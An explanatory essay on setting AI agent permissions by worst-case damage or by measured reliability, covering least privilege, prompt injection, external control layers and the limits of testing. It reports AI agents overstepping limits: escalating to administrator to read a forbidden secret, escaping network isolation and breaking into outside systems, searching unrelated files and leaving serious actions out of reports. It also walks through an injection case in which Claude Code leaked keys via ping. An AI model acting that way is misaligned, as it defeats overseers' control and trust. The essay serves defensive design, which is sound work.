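# Setting AI agent permissions by assumed failure or by measured reliability

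## What AI agents are allowed to do, and two ways to decide it

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that carries out a task by choosing and taking actions through tools such as a payment system, a database or a browser. One way to decide what the agent may do with those tools is to work out how much damage it could do if its reasoning failed, and give it only as much authority as the people relying on it could tolerate being misused. The other is to measure how well the agent performs, in tests or on the job, and give it more authority if it does well. Employers use both methods with people. A bank limits how much any cashier can pay out, however honest the cashier is, and promotes cashiers who do well.

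Suppose a shop's customer-service agent handles 1,000 requests a day. About 50 end in a refund, averaging $40 and paid from an account that holds $2 million. A person checks the account once a day. How much should the shop let the agent refund?

### From a model's output to a payment

The language model inside an agent produces text, and other software carries out the actions. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The developer gives the model a list of tools, with a description of each and the inputs it takes. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request containing the tool's name and the inputs. Ordinary software around the model reads the request, runs the operation and returns the result. The model then makes another request or gives a final answer. For a few tools, such as web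 search, Anthropic's servers run the code, but the model still only makes the request.

OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop and lists issuing refunds for lost orders among the actions a developer might let a model take. Suppose a customer of the shop writes that a parcel never arrived. The model requests the order record, the shop's software fetches it, and the model then requests a refund. No money moves until the shop's software sends the refund request to a payment company, along with a credential, and the company accepts it.

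The credential is usually an API key, a secret string that tells the payment company which account a request concerns and what the sender may do there. According to *Restricted API keys*, a guide from the payment company Stripe, anyone holding an account's secret key can do anything in the account, including creating charges, issuing refunds, reading customer data and triggering payouts. For a restricted key, the shop chooses "none", "read" or "write" access to each kind of resource, with "none" as the default, and any request beyond those permissions gets an error message. A model whose key doesn't cover payouts therefore can't send money to a stranger's bank account that way, even if it requests the payout.

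Each such technical right to perform an action on a system is a permission, and an agent's authority is everything its permissions let it do. Developers can also limit that authority outside the key. OpenAI advises them not to make the model fill in values the software already has. If the customer has picked an order from a menu, the code can supply the order number, so the refund tool should have no field for it. The model still decides whether to refund, but it can no longer refund the wrong order. The settings "none", "read" and "write" apply to kinds of action, so a dollar limit has to be set elsewhere, such as in the shop's own code between the model and Stripe.

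This arrangement separates roles that older software mostly combined. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that the actor choosing the action, the user who asked for the task, the software holding the credential and the service receiving the request may all be different. A valid key therefore shows that the request came through the shop's software, but not whether anyone with the authority to decide wanted that particular refund.

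### Capability, authority and autonomy

People often conflate three properties of an agent that a developer can change separately. Capability is what the agent can do. Authority is what its permissions let it do. Autonomy is how much it decides and does without a person's approval.

If the shop replaces its model with a newer one that reads more languages and is better at spotting forged receipts, but keeps the same key and approval rules, only capability has increased.

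Now suppose the shop keeps the old model and the old rules, but adds a payout tool and replaces the agent's restricted key with the secret one. The agent now has more authority, because it can send the shop's money to outside bank accounts, but it is no more capable than before and is supervised just as closely.

For autonomy there is a ready-made case in Stripe's *API keys*. A shop can tag a restricted key as belonging to an autonomous agent. The tagged key carries the same permissions as an untagged one, but Stripe's default rules then hold back payouts, refunds and changes to the account's configuration until a designated reviewer approves them. The model is the same and so is the permission to refund, but a person now stands between the request and the money. (The line between autonomy and authority does blur a little here. An approval rule that Stripe enforces also shrinks what a failing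 agent could do alone. A sentence in the agent's instructions telling it to ask first does not, since it works only for as long as the agent follows it.)

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design decision and need not rise with capability. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can run unsupervised in the background all day, while a very capable agent may have to consult its user before every step. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, makes a similar distinction in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), using two versions of a software-engineering agent. The first can search and read any file at its own discretion but cannot write to any. The second has more authority but less autonomy, because it can browse the web and modify files but needs a person's approval at each step.

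*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from ExxonMobil, compares agents with employees, who may be able to do a job and still need a signature before doing it. In this framework, capability sets an upper bound on autonomy, since a system that can't plan a workflow shouldn't be left to run one. Below that bound, an agent's autonomy depends on how much harm it could do, how reversible that harm would be, and how ready the organisation is to answer for it. A coding agent's commits to a source repository can be rolled back, but control commands sent to an industrial chemical process can't be, however well the agent scores on benchmarks.

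People mix these properties up partly because capability is the easiest to measure. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and benchmarks, notes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. A rising score could lead to wider permissions without anyone having argued that it should.

Capability also differs from measured reliability, which is how often an agent behaves correctly in tests or in recorded use. A capability evaluation shows what a model can do, even if it doesn't usually do it. The shop's agent may be able to recognise a forged receipt and still miss many of them. The most sensible version of the rival view rests on reliability, because a shop owner cares about what the agent will do with the next customer, not about its best performance.

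### Least privilege

Limiting a program's permissions is a much older idea than language models. Its standard statement comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder's paper on computers shared by many people. One of their eight design principles was least privilege, the rule that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that the rule "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error". They added that it leaves fewer programs to audit when someone has misused a privilege. Their argument therefore covered honest mistakes as well as attacks.

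In one of their examples, an airline reservation clerk can make and cancel bookings. Although nobody doubts that the clerk could print a list of reservations correctly, the airline may withhold that power so that a police request for a passenger list goes to the right level of management.

Saltzer and Schroeder paired this with fail-safe defaults, which means starting from no access and requiring a reason for each grant. With this approach, a mistake usually means that the system refuses something it should have allowed, and someone soon complains. With a list of forbidden actions, a mistake usually means that the system allows something it should have refused, which may go unnoticed. Stripe's default of "none" follows the same logic. Saltzer and Schroeder did not treat any of their eight principles as absolute. A design that violates one deserves a careful second look, but may turn out to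 be fine.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) restates the rule for agents as the minimum permissions needed for the current task and context, adjusted as the task changes. This is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program, which does one thing, so its programmer can list what it needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) says that a language model can compute many different kinds of function, in effect representing all possible programs at once. Its needs can't be listed in advance because they depend on a request that hasn't arrived yet. The usual response is to give the agent every tool all the time.

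Excess permission was normal before AI agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud systems in which accounts used 1% of their permissions, and another study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub had more privilege than they needed. Agents don't seem to avoid using excess permission. In another study the paper cites, covering 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents picked an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases when a weaker one would have worked.

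Experiments can show which tools a task needs. *PRISM* (2026) takes tools away from an agent, records how much its chance of completing the task falls, and trains a model to predict which tools matter without testing every combination. This cut each role's permissions by 78.3%, while agents still completed 78.2% of tasks. It also cut the blast radius (the systems, data, money and people that one failure can reach) to 15.9% of its size under full authorisation.

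All of this work addresses what the task needs. The shop's agent fairly clearly needs to read orders and issue refunds, and it doesn't need to trigger payouts. But that hardly settles how much it may refund. If the shop ships a faulty batch of kettles, the task may need many refunds in one afternoon, and least privilege gives no reason to refuse them.

Asking what we could bear to lose is different from asking what the task needs, and the answers can conflict. A task may need a permission whose misuse would do more harm than its owner could tolerate. The principle of least privilege would allow that permission, but the owner should hesitate to grant it. In other cases, the owner could easily tolerate the misuse of a permission that the task doesn't need. Neither question is about how often the agent is right, which depends on the model and the requests it receives.

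### Prompt injection and the reach of a failure

Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads that makes it follow someone else's instructions. It works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written jointly with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, gives the example of a phishing email whose hidden instructions lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware. In the shop, a complaint about a late parcel might contain a paragraph written to look like a note from the manager, telling the agent to refund the customer's last ten orders.

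Surapani and colleagues treat this more as a way around authorisation than as a flaw in the model, since an outsider can use text to act with the authority of the person the agent works for. In the shop's case, every technical check would pass because the key is valid, the shop's own software sent the request, and the agent has permission to issue refunds.

The extent of such a failure has little to do with how it began. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a company that gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises one low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, gains the agent's access, and can then modify contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert.

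Blast radius is what a failure can reach. Worst-case damage is the greatest harm an agent could do with its authority before someone stops it, so it also depends on how long that takes. For the shop, worst-case damage depends as much on the daily check as on the account balance, and with no cap on refunds, losses on the worst day could be far larger than usual.

### Two answers to the shop's question

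Suppose the shop sets the refund limit by measured reliability. It runs the agent on old refund requests and compares the agent's decisions with the ones it knows to be right. If the agent does as well as the shop's experienced staff, it may refund whatever each case calls for, up to the full price of the order, without approval, just as they can. There is no fixed daily limit. If a later version scores worse, the shop takes back some of that freedom. Two advantages of this method are that it tests the agent on the work the shop wants done and that customers don't have to wait for money they are owed because the agent has reached a limit.

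Suppose instead that the shop sets the limit by the loss it could bear. The owner works out how much the business could safely lose between one daily check and the next, and the agent can refund no more than that in a day. Software outside the model enforces the limit, and any further refunds wait for a person. The limit is the same however good the agent is. To set it, the owner has to understand the shop's finances and how quickly someone would notice a problem, but doesn't need to know anything about language models. However, an agent that got every refund wrong could waste the full amount every day without breaking a rule, so the limit alone doesn't show whether the agent is worth having.

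Real deployments can use both methods. IMDA describes how Dayos, a company that sells business automation, decided what its own IT-support agent could do. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent resets passwords without an engineer but isn't allowed to make security changes. The agent's error rate wasn't one of the criteria, but Dayos says it will reconsider some of the forbidden actions once better safeguards have proved reliable in real use.

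## The case for assuming the agent will fail

A refund limit that stays the same however well the agent performs ignores information the shop already has, so it needs a justification. The usual one has five premises ("operator" means whoever deploys the agent and answers for what it does):

1. An agent's reasoning will sometimes fail in ways its operator cannot foresee.
2. Tests cannot show that harmful failures are rare enough for high-stakes authority.
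3. The operator can work out beforehand the worst damage that a given set of permissions allows.
4. Limits on those permissions hold whatever the agent does.
5. The usefulness that the limits cost is worth giving up.

The conclusion is that the operator should grant only authority whose worst-case damage is tolerable.

### What a limit does when nobody knows the failure rate

Suppose the shop's agent has some chance, p, each day of going wrong badly enough to pay out everything it can before the daily check. With no limit on refunds, the expected daily loss from such failures is p times $2 million. If p is 1 in 100,000, that is $20 a day, less than one average refund, and the owner could reasonably ignore it. If p is 1 in 1,000, it is $2,000 a day, as much as the shop normally pays out in refunds. The decision therefore depends on p, and if premise 2 is right, no test the owner could run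 will settle which figure to believe.

With a limit of $5,000 a day, the expected loss falls to 5 cents if p is 1 in 100,000 and to $5 if it is 1 in 1,000. The owner still doesn't know p, but it no longer matters much. Even if the agent were certain to fail today, the shop would lose $5,000 before someone noticed. (Averages also flatter the arrangement with no limit. A shop that loses $2 million may have to close, and then it never sees the good days that would have made up for the bad one.)

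The argument works only if premises 3 and 4 are true. If the agent can lose the shop money in some way other than refunds, the $5,000 doesn't cover everything the shop could lose. The software that enforces the limit also has to work when the agent fails.

Premise 5 is about the limit's drawback. On a normal day the limit delays no one, because it is two and a half times the usual total. But if the faulty kettles lead to 1,000 claims of $40 in one afternoon, the agent can pay only 125 of them, and the other 875 customers have to wait for a person to handle their claims.

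### Why people believe the premises

Unforeseen failures don't require an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because installing them means rebooting. Attackers add to the problem. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because databases treat commands and data differently. Language models don't, so David C calls them "inherently confusable" and warns that nobody may ever fully stop prompt injection.

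The attacks can look quite ordinary. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It reads like a colleague's note about a company restructuring. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* points out that when developers train a model never to do something, the guarantee holds only with some probability. That probability depends on what the model is reading at the time, which an attacker can influence. The six agencies go further and say that gaps in current evaluations make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably.

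To work out the possible damage, David C has the operator imagine an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools and ask what the worst outcome would be, without considering the model at all. For the shop's agent, which has two or three tools, this takes an afternoon. The worst case for a browser agent is also easy to state, but it is roughly as bad as a stranger sitting at the user's computer. OpenAI's *Hardening Atlas against prompt injection*, about the company's own browser, notes that such an agent can do much of what its user can, so a successful attack might forward private email, send money or delete files.

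A limit has to be enforced outside the model to hold whatever the agent does. IMDA recommends access controls that stop an agent from calling a tool, rather than prompts that tell it not to, because a model can ignore a prompt.

Whether restricting an agent is worth the lost usefulness is a value judgement, and the answer will vary. Dayos lets its IT-support agent resolve 60% of tickets without an engineer. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%. The agent replaced older software and cut licensing costs by $121,000 a year, so Dayos kept most of the benefit. Dayos was lucky, though, that dangerous requests were a small share of the total.

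### The strict version and the ceiling version

The conclusion rules out some permissions but leaves open how much of the remaining authority a particular agent should get. In the strict version, worst-case damage alone sets an agent's authority, so if the shop can bear to lose $5,000 a day, any agent it uses may refund that much. The ceiling version treats $5,000 a day as the most any agent can have and uses measured reliability to set each agent's limit. A new agent might start at $500 a day and move up after a good month.

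Despite its name, the strict version is the more generous of the two to a bad agent.

Both versions assume that agents fail in unforeseeable ways, that operators can calculate the damage, and that limits hold (premises 1, 3 and 4). The ceiling version uses premise 2 only as written, for high-stakes authority, and assumes that tests are informative about ordinary mistakes. The strict version depends on the much stronger claim that test results should make no difference even when little is at stake. This is hard to believe, because testing an agent on a few hundred old refund requests would easily reveal if it gets 1 in 20 wrong.

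The shop may be able to bear a $5,000 loss once but not every day, which would add up to more than $1.8 million a year. So a defender of the strict version can't dismiss the error rate on the grounds that any loss within the limit is tolerable by definition. The owner could lower the limit until even a year of daily losses would be tolerable, but a good agent would then be much less useful, so the strict version also needs a stronger premise 5. Or the owner could keep the limit and watch how the agent does, which amounts to adopting the ceiling version.

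People who build or sell access controls state the strict version most plainly. Oso's *How to prevent over permissioned agents*, from a company that sells authorisation software, tells readers to ask of an agent "What's the worst it can do with its available toolset?" rather than whether it will usually behave. tianpan.co's *Agent Blast Radius* (2026), an engineering blog post, asks nearly the same question about an agent that "reasons incorrectly". As a quick check, Oso suggests considering the maximum damage from a single incorrect tool call. That would mislead the shop, whose largest single refund might be $300, because the danger is that the agent makes thousands of refunds.

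OpenAI gives an example very similar to the shop, in which a customer-service agent, human or AI, can give refunds and some customers will try to mislead it. OpenAI says that ordinary software should limit how much each customer can receive. One attacker with hundreds of accounts could still collect up to the limit on each. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist such manipulation better than a person would, but for now it advises developers to put the same controls on an agent as on a human in the same job.

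### Government guidance

The best-known official statement of the argument is in guidance that six cyber agencies issued in May 2026. The agencies said that until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and should put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". This matches premises 1 and 5 almost word for word, but the "until" makes the whole position provisional. The agencies' reason for it would weaken if testing improved enough.

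The agencies' detailed advice fits the ceiling version. They say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. Within those limits, they recommend deploying agents in phases, with more access and independence over time, and evaluating them continuously to decide when to expand or reduce their scope. They also want operators to keep trust scores for agents and lower them after odd behaviour. Relying on evaluations in this way is consistent with the agencies' view that reliable validation is nearly impossible, because the evaluations decide only how much low-risk work an agent gets, and a mistake there is tolerable. The agencies separately ask for mechanisms that stop an agent approved for low-risk tasks from moving on to riskier ones by itself.

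David C's post is harder to classify. David C measures impact by the worst case, prefers safeguards that contain no language model, and endorses the rule that a model processing text from some party should have only the privileges that party would have. An agent reading email from strangers would then have no tools that a stranger shouldn't have. The rule would be severe for the shop, since every refund request comes from a customer and no customer may issue refunds. David C also considers likelihood, recommending techniques that make injection harder and monitoring for failed attempts, and says that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. The post doesn't discuss whether an agent with a good record should get more privileges.

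In Singapore's framework, IMDA explicitly defines risk as a function of likelihood and impact. The impact factors include how much error the work can tolerate, whether the agent can see sensitive data, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether anyone can undo its actions. Likelihood depends on the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and of the system, exposure to outside systems, and whether an outside company supplies the agent. None of these likelihood factors is a measured error rate, so an operator could complete the whole assessment before running the agent. Testing comes later in the framework, just before deployment.

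IMDA also sets no fixed ceiling. It asks the operator to weigh risks against benefits, apply limits, then decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. An operator could therefore accept a risk of severe harm if the harm seemed unlikely enough, which is inconsistent with the five-premise argument. Some of the companies in the framework have added firmer limits. The drug company MSD sorts agents into five levels of agency. Before enabling the higher levels, it is building software to enforce its policies while agents run. It also keeps outside vendors' agents within the vendors' own platforms by default. At Bank of Singapore, agents draft memos on where a client's wealth came from, but people make every decision about the client.

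Official advice has continued in the same direction since May. In August the NCSC responded to several incidents of unsanctioned agent activity with interim advice to limit their impact through isolation, human oversight and tight access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* that in October three American agencies published ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting and recovering from incidents with rogue agents.

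### Two papers that treat the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by security researchers from institutions including Google, NVIDIA and several universities, proposes treating an agent's model the way an operating system treats an unknown program. Ordinary software outside the model checks every requested action against a written policy and blocks whatever the policy forbids. The checks don't rely on any assumption about the model's behaviour, so they are the same whether a forbidden action comes from an attacker, a mistake or the model's own aims.

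One of the eleven attacks it analyses involved Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Instructions hidden in a code file told the agent to read secret keys and send them out using ping, a command that tests whether another computer is reachable. Claude Code asked for a person's approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but its designers had mistakenly exempted ping. Training the model to spot such instructions would have made the attack less likely, but requiring approval for ping would have let a person block any attack that used it, however the attacker worded the instructions.

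The paper answers two opposing objections. The first is that robust models and model-based defences are enough. The paper accepts that these can stop many attacks, and that outside controls take engineering effort and make agents slower and less useful. But instructions in natural language are ambiguous, so a model that decides for itself what it may do can misread them. Its behaviour can also vary from run to run, and an attacker can look for changes in wording that make it fail. Adding a second model as a guard helps less than it might seem to, because attackers can tailor one part of an attack to each model and get past both.

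The other objection is that a capable enough agent will break out of any system built to contain it, and a real incident lends this some support. During internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, with some of the models' safeguards off, agents used a shared service for downloading software packages to get around network restrictions and to communicate between runs that OpenAI had meant to isolate. They broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No outside attacker was directing them. The paper replies that the containment had gaps which established principles already forbid. For example, the package service could make unauthorised requests on the agents' behalf, and nothing checked them. This is a fair answer to the objection, but it narrows premise 4 to correctly built limits. The paper concedes that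 such limits are difficult to build when containment depends on large, general-purpose services.

In *PARALLAX*, Fokou (2026) assumes that an attacker already controls the model completely. The proposed design runs the model in a process that can't access files, networks or tools. The model can only propose actions to a separate program, which checks them in up to four stages: fixed rules, then pattern-matching with a small classifier, then a second language model, then a person. If a check crashes or the person doesn't answer, the program blocks the action.

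To test this, Fokou skipped the model and fed 280 harmful actions directly to the checks. The default settings blocked 277 of them and none of 50 legitimate actions. The strictest settings blocked all 280, but also 18 of the 50 legitimate actions. These results probably overstate the protection, because Fokou found gaps in the rules during testing and closed them before recording the figures. The second language model also decided about a quarter of the harmful cases, so part of the protection still depends on a model's judgement.

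Fokou also reports a result that supports relying on measured reliability. In preliminary runs with the models in place, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B refused every attack, with or without the checks. Qwen 2.5 3B, a small model with less safety training, complied with harmful requests in a brief trial. Fokou therefore describes the design as insurance in case a model's training fails. That description seems right, and it means that the case for the design depends on how much of a burden the checks impose.

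Neither paper quite reaches the conclusion of the five-premise argument. Both are mainly about whether to allow each action, not how much harm the allowed actions could do in total. Fokou says explicitly that the design does not cover a flood of individually legitimate actions, which requires rate limits and quotas. The shop's daily limit is one such quota. Fokou also cites a principle from the software-security foundation OWASP, that autonomy should be "earned and bounded, not granted by default", which is a fair summary of the ceiling version.

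### The rival view

If one agent gets 1 refund in 20 wrong and another gets 1 in 10,000 wrong, an owner who looks only at worst-case damage gives both the same spending limit, because a hijacked copy of either could spend the same money. Someone who favours measured reliability would object that this ignores the most useful thing the owner knows. It also gives developers less reason to make agents careful, since a careful agent gets no more authority than a careless one.

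We routinely give people authority whose worst-case damage we could not tolerate. A bus company gives every driver the power to cause a crash that kills forty passengers, and it relies on driving tests, supervision and records to keep the risk low. If it granted only authority whose worst-case damage was tolerable, it would have no buses on the road. A defender of the argument can answer that there are decades of accident figures for bus drivers and nothing comparable for agents. That may well be right, but the argument then depends almost entirely on premise 2.

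Withholding authority from an agent can also do harm. The work it isn't allowed to do usually goes to a person, and if that person makes more mistakes than the agent would, the limit adds errors. People also get worse at reviewing requests when they have too many. IMDA warns of alert fatigue and of automation bias (trusting an automated system too much), and says that continuous human oversight of every agent's work becomes impractical at scale. These harms occur every week, even though the disaster the limit guards against may never happen.

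The ceiling version resolves the complaint about the two agents, because the owner can let the better one refund the full $5,000 and limit the worse one to $500. It doesn't help the customers with faulty kettles, who wait just as long once the agent has paid out $5,000, even if it is wrong only once in 10,000 refunds.

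## What tests can show about rare and harmful failures

A bus company can trust its drivers because it has decades of accident figures. The shop has no such record for its agent, but it can produce some figures by testing. Suppose it gives the agent 3,000 old refund requests, with payments switched off, and finds no harmful failures. Refunding a stranger for somebody else's order would count as harmful, but an ordinary slip would not. After this result, the owner might well feel ready to remove the refund limit.

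### How far a clean test goes

Let p be the chance that the agent fails harmfully on any one request. If the requests are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To see how bad the agent could be despite a clean test, find the value of p at which a test that clean would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. An agent with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests.

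For 3,000 requests without a harmful failure, the bound is 1 in 1,000. The shop handles 1,000 requests a day, so this result is compatible with one harmful failure every day. The agent may be much better than that, but many imperfect agents would have produced the same result as a perfect one. If the test had found one harmful failure, the bound would have risen to about 4.7/n, or nearly five harmful failures every three days.

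A bigger test gives a lower bound, at a price. Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Meltdowns*, a study of what agents do when they run into errors, paid about 45 cents for each run with OpenAI's GPT-5. At that price, the shop's options look like this:

| Clean test requests | 95% upper bound on failures | At 1,000 requests a day | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | ten a day | $135 |
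| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | one a day | $1,350 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | one every ten days | $13,500 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | one every 2.7 years | $1.35 million |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | one every 274 years | $135 million |

Without a refund limit, the owner needs to know whether the daily chance of losing the whole $2 million is closer to 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. It takes 3 million test requests without a failure to rule out a chance higher than 1 in 1,000, and 300 million to rule out one higher than 1 in 100,000. The larger test would cost the owner $135 million to protect $2 million.

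These figures are also optimistic, because they hold only if the test requests resemble future customer requests, someone notices every failure, and the agent stays the same. If the developer replaces the model, the old results are for a different agent, so strictly speaking the count starts again.

### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem long before language-model agents existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, considers software whose failure could kill people. In aviation, the target for such software is around one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that software meets this target takes three billion hours of testing without a failure. That would take about 340,000 years on one computer, or 34 years on 10,000 computers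 running in parallel.

Butler and Finelli examined two ways around the problem. One was to record how the time between failures lengthens as programmers fix faults, then extrapolate the trend. They found that this still takes far too much testing when the target failure rate is so low. The other was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 uses, and their failures are independent, they fail together only once in 100 million. But nobody can assume independence, and checking it at that level means waiting for failures that coincide, which takes as long as the testing this method was meant to replace. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already reported evidence against independence in 1986. They ran a million test inputs through 27 separately written versions of one program, and the versions failed on the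 same inputs much more often than independence would predict.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, partly by asking what someone should believe after watching a program run without failing. If the observer starts with no useful opinion about the failure rate, then after t hours without a failure there is about an even chance of getting through another t hours. For the shop, suppose the owner begins by treating every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean requests, the chance that the next m will also be clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After a clean test of 3,000 requests, or three days' worth, the chance that the next three days' requests will also be clean is almost exactly one half.

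An owner with good prior reasons to expect a very low failure rate can be more confident than this. Such reasons include sound engineering practice and knowledge of a system's structure. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining them with test results would help, but not enough to validate the most demanding targets. Aircraft software may have been as reliable as its builders hoped, but that was difficult to demonstrate beforehand.

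Agent tests cost cents and can run thousands at a time, and a shop doesn't need a failure rate anywhere near as low as one in a billion. A large developer could afford 3 million runs. But before testing, there is less reason to expect reliability from an agent than from a flight computer, because nobody can read a language model's weights the way an engineer reads a program, and because people have already seen agents fail in odd ways.

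### Reliability on ordinary tasks

Most published scores give the share of tasks that an agent completed, usually from one attempt at each, and aren't designed to measure rare failures. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what such scores leave out. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that need web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, including refunds, which makes it unusually close to the shop's case.

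Each model attempted each task five times under identical conditions. Rabanser and colleagues also reworded the instructions, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed the format of the data that came back, and asked the agents how confident they were. From this they calculated twelve metrics in four groups:

- Consistency is whether repeated runs give the same outcome, take similar steps and use similar resources.
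- Robustness is whether success holds up when tools fail, formats change or someone rephrases the request.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and whether it is higher on the tasks it gets right.
- Safety is how often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violation is.

Outcome consistency, for example, is the average over all tasks of (2s − 1)², where s is the agent's success rate on a task. An agent that succeeds or fails in all five attempts at a task scores 1 on it, because its user knows what to expect. An agent that succeeds in four of the five scores only 0.36.

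Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose a good deal but overall reliability rose only a little, improving moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many models still did worse when a customer asked to "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Calibration, the match between confidence and success, improved noticeably.

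Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall score because violations are rare and vary enormously in severity. An average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1%. They report safety separately, as 1 minus the chance of a violation times its average severity, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. But an agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a low-severity one in 4%. The severity scale also stops at 1, so it can't distinguish exposing one customer's address from exposing every customer's.

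On τ-bench, the newest models broke rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. Every model's most common violation was getting a charge or refund wrong, but the shop can't use this test to decide how much money to put at risk. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 airline tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each model attempted each task five times, for a total of 130 runs. If a model had no serious violations in those runs, the rule of three would put its rate of serious violations below 2.3%, or fewer than 23 a day at the shop. That limit is too optimistic, because five attempts at one task are not five independent samples of what customers ask for.

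METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a figure called the time horizon, which people often take for a measure of reliability. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve relating the time a task takes a person to the model's chance of completing it. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon, at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is always shorter. In November 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. Models have since moved on to much longer tasks, so these lengths are out of date, but the gap still shows how much the horizon can shrink when a higher success rate is required. An owner who heard that this agent could do nearly five hours' work should have expected it to fail at about half the tasks of that length.

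METR's curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, so anyone can extend it to 99.9%, and with those two figures it gives a horizon of about an eighth of a second. This result is absurd because METR has only a couple of hundred tasks, far too few to locate a 99.9% horizon. Time horizons are very useful for following capability, but a failure on one of these tasks usually means only that the work didn't get done, so even a perfect curve wouldn't show how likely an agent is to do harm.

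### When ordinary errors set off harmful ones

So far we have assumed that the agent faces a random sample of ordinary requests, but attackers choose prompt injections to make it misbehave. In a month-long contest in 2025, people tried 1.8 million times to make 22 models misbehave and succeeded 62,000 times, according to Gray Swan (2025), the AI security company that ran it. An attacker who finds wording that works will keep using it, so the agent's failure rate on last year's refund requests does little to predict how often it will fail next week.

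This problem can arise without an attacker. Jha and colleagues gave agents simple jobs, such as summarising a file or fetching data from a web page, and arranged for something ordinary to go wrong. The file was missing, the agent lacked permission to open it, or the website returned an error for too many requests. They looked for 13 kinds of unsafe behaviour, including bypassing access controls, searching unrelated files, contacting strangers and making false claims in the final report.

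In 1,297 of 2,000 runs with a simulated error (65%), the agent did at least one of these things at medium or high severity. The count includes some that an agent planned or attempted without success. In 406 runs where nothing went wrong and the agent completed the task, there was one medium-severity behaviour and none of high severity. Agents left about half of the serious behaviours out of their final reports to the user. More reasoning effort made no difference to how often this happened. Five of the 13 behaviours became steadily more common in newer and larger OpenAI models.

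One agent without permission to read a file searched the computer until it found a log showing that it could act as administrator. Without ever opening the file, it used that power to print the system's settings, which contained the secret it was looking for and the researchers' OpenAI key.

A trial run went more seriously wrong when an agent had to read a text file on a researcher's website and the file didn't exist. The agent guessed at other addresses, found the researcher's GitHub account and read every text file there. One file was a well-known set of safety-test questions that included requests for help with making a bioweapon. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account the agent was using, and the matter eventually reached the university's administration and campus security.

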